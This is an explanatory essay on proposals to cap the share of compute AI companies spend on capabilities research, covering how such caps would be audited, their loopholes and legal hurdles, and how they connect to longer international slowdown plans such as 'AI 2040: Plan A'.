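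AI judges can also be too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4 per cent of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 56 per cent but wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. If auditors relied on such a model, the wording of the prompt could decide whether a safety case passed.

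### A cap on research compute

A cap on the compute that companies use for AI research avoids these judgements, because auditors check how a company used its chips instead of predicting what a model will do. Larsen and Dean propose that companies do this in three steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with details such as the user, the type of chip and the hours.
2. It uses AI and human reviewers to classify each job by whether it helps to make models more capable, and converts the hours on different chips into a common unit.
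3. It publishes the share of compute that went to each purpose, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. This closes a loophole but would discourage safety work that happens to make models more useful.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent to serve customers. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI very rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They published the plan quickly and are not very confident in any of its details.

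A cut from 64 to 15 per cent of total compute reduces research compute to less than a quarter of its original amount. But assuming the company's total compute doubled every year, 15 per cent of it would exceed that original amount in a little over two years. Westover suggests limits that would not loosen as total compute grows, including a complete ban on using compute for AI research or a ceiling of 10 per cent of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026.

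Where the compute goes instead also matters. Larsen and Dean's example moves most of it to customers, whose share rises to 51 per cent, while research unrelated to capabilities rises only from 4 to 11 per cent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves compute from its customers to safety research early, without slowing capabilities research. If development at full speed had a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, this would cut the risk to 51 per cent. Among the rules Gan tested, those that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. The model has a preset limit on how long any capability can be delayed, so it is weak evidence about a long halt. Lifland and colleagues would reserve 25 per cent of compute for safety research and make companies publish the code and results. Auditors would then not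 have to decide what counts as safety, and a company that used this compute to improve capabilities would give away its discoveries.

A cap slows safe work along with dangerous work, and it delays dangerous models without blocking their release. The think tank IFP proposes a compromise in which limits begin only when automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. Deciding when to start the limits would then require evidence. Governments could also use a cap to set the overall pace and audits to block particular models. Westover accepts that risk assessment should help set the pace, but he doesn't want to rely on it alone.

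A cap would be easier to verify than to impose. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that auditors with comprehensive access to the major companies could verify even a joint American and Chinese slowdown without new technology. But a reader of the August proposals wrote that no American statute mentions compute allocation, and estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Unless the government acted that fast, a January cap would depend on companies adopting it voluntarily.

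### *AI 2040: Plan A* and how the limits would end

Larsen and Dean think a year's delay is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, either MIRI's treaty or Plan A, which they wrote with four co-authors.

The AI Futures Project offers its detailed scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation, not a forecast, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an international agreement before either imposes serious rules at home. Lifland and colleagues have since written that it may be better to start with American rules and expand them into an agreement. A research cap that delayed superintelligence by one year would provide a tenth of the delay in Plan A, and governments would have to negotiate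 the other nine years before that delay ran out.

Plan A would control the pace of development without stopping it. A secret project would therefore probably gain less than under a complete ban, because it would have to compete with legal systems that kept improving. But someone would have to keep deciding what pace was safe. Westover says governments should decide partly by assessing the risk of deploying particular models, whether under Plan A, an international ban or his own fallback. His fallback, if a ban proves impossible, is to sabotage China's AI work and spend the extra lead on safety.

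These limits therefore postpone the need for safety evidence. Westover's preferred ban would last until there was a science of how to build powerful AI safely, and governments would have to judge when that science was good enough. The delay is useful if researchers spend it learning to make that judgement. A modest sign of progress would be that experts who had not yet talked to each other agreed on which safety arguments are sound far more often than the researchers in TASTE agreed about proposals. If experts still could not agree, a cap with an expiry date would lapse without anyone having shown that AI was safe, and a cap that waited for the science might never end.
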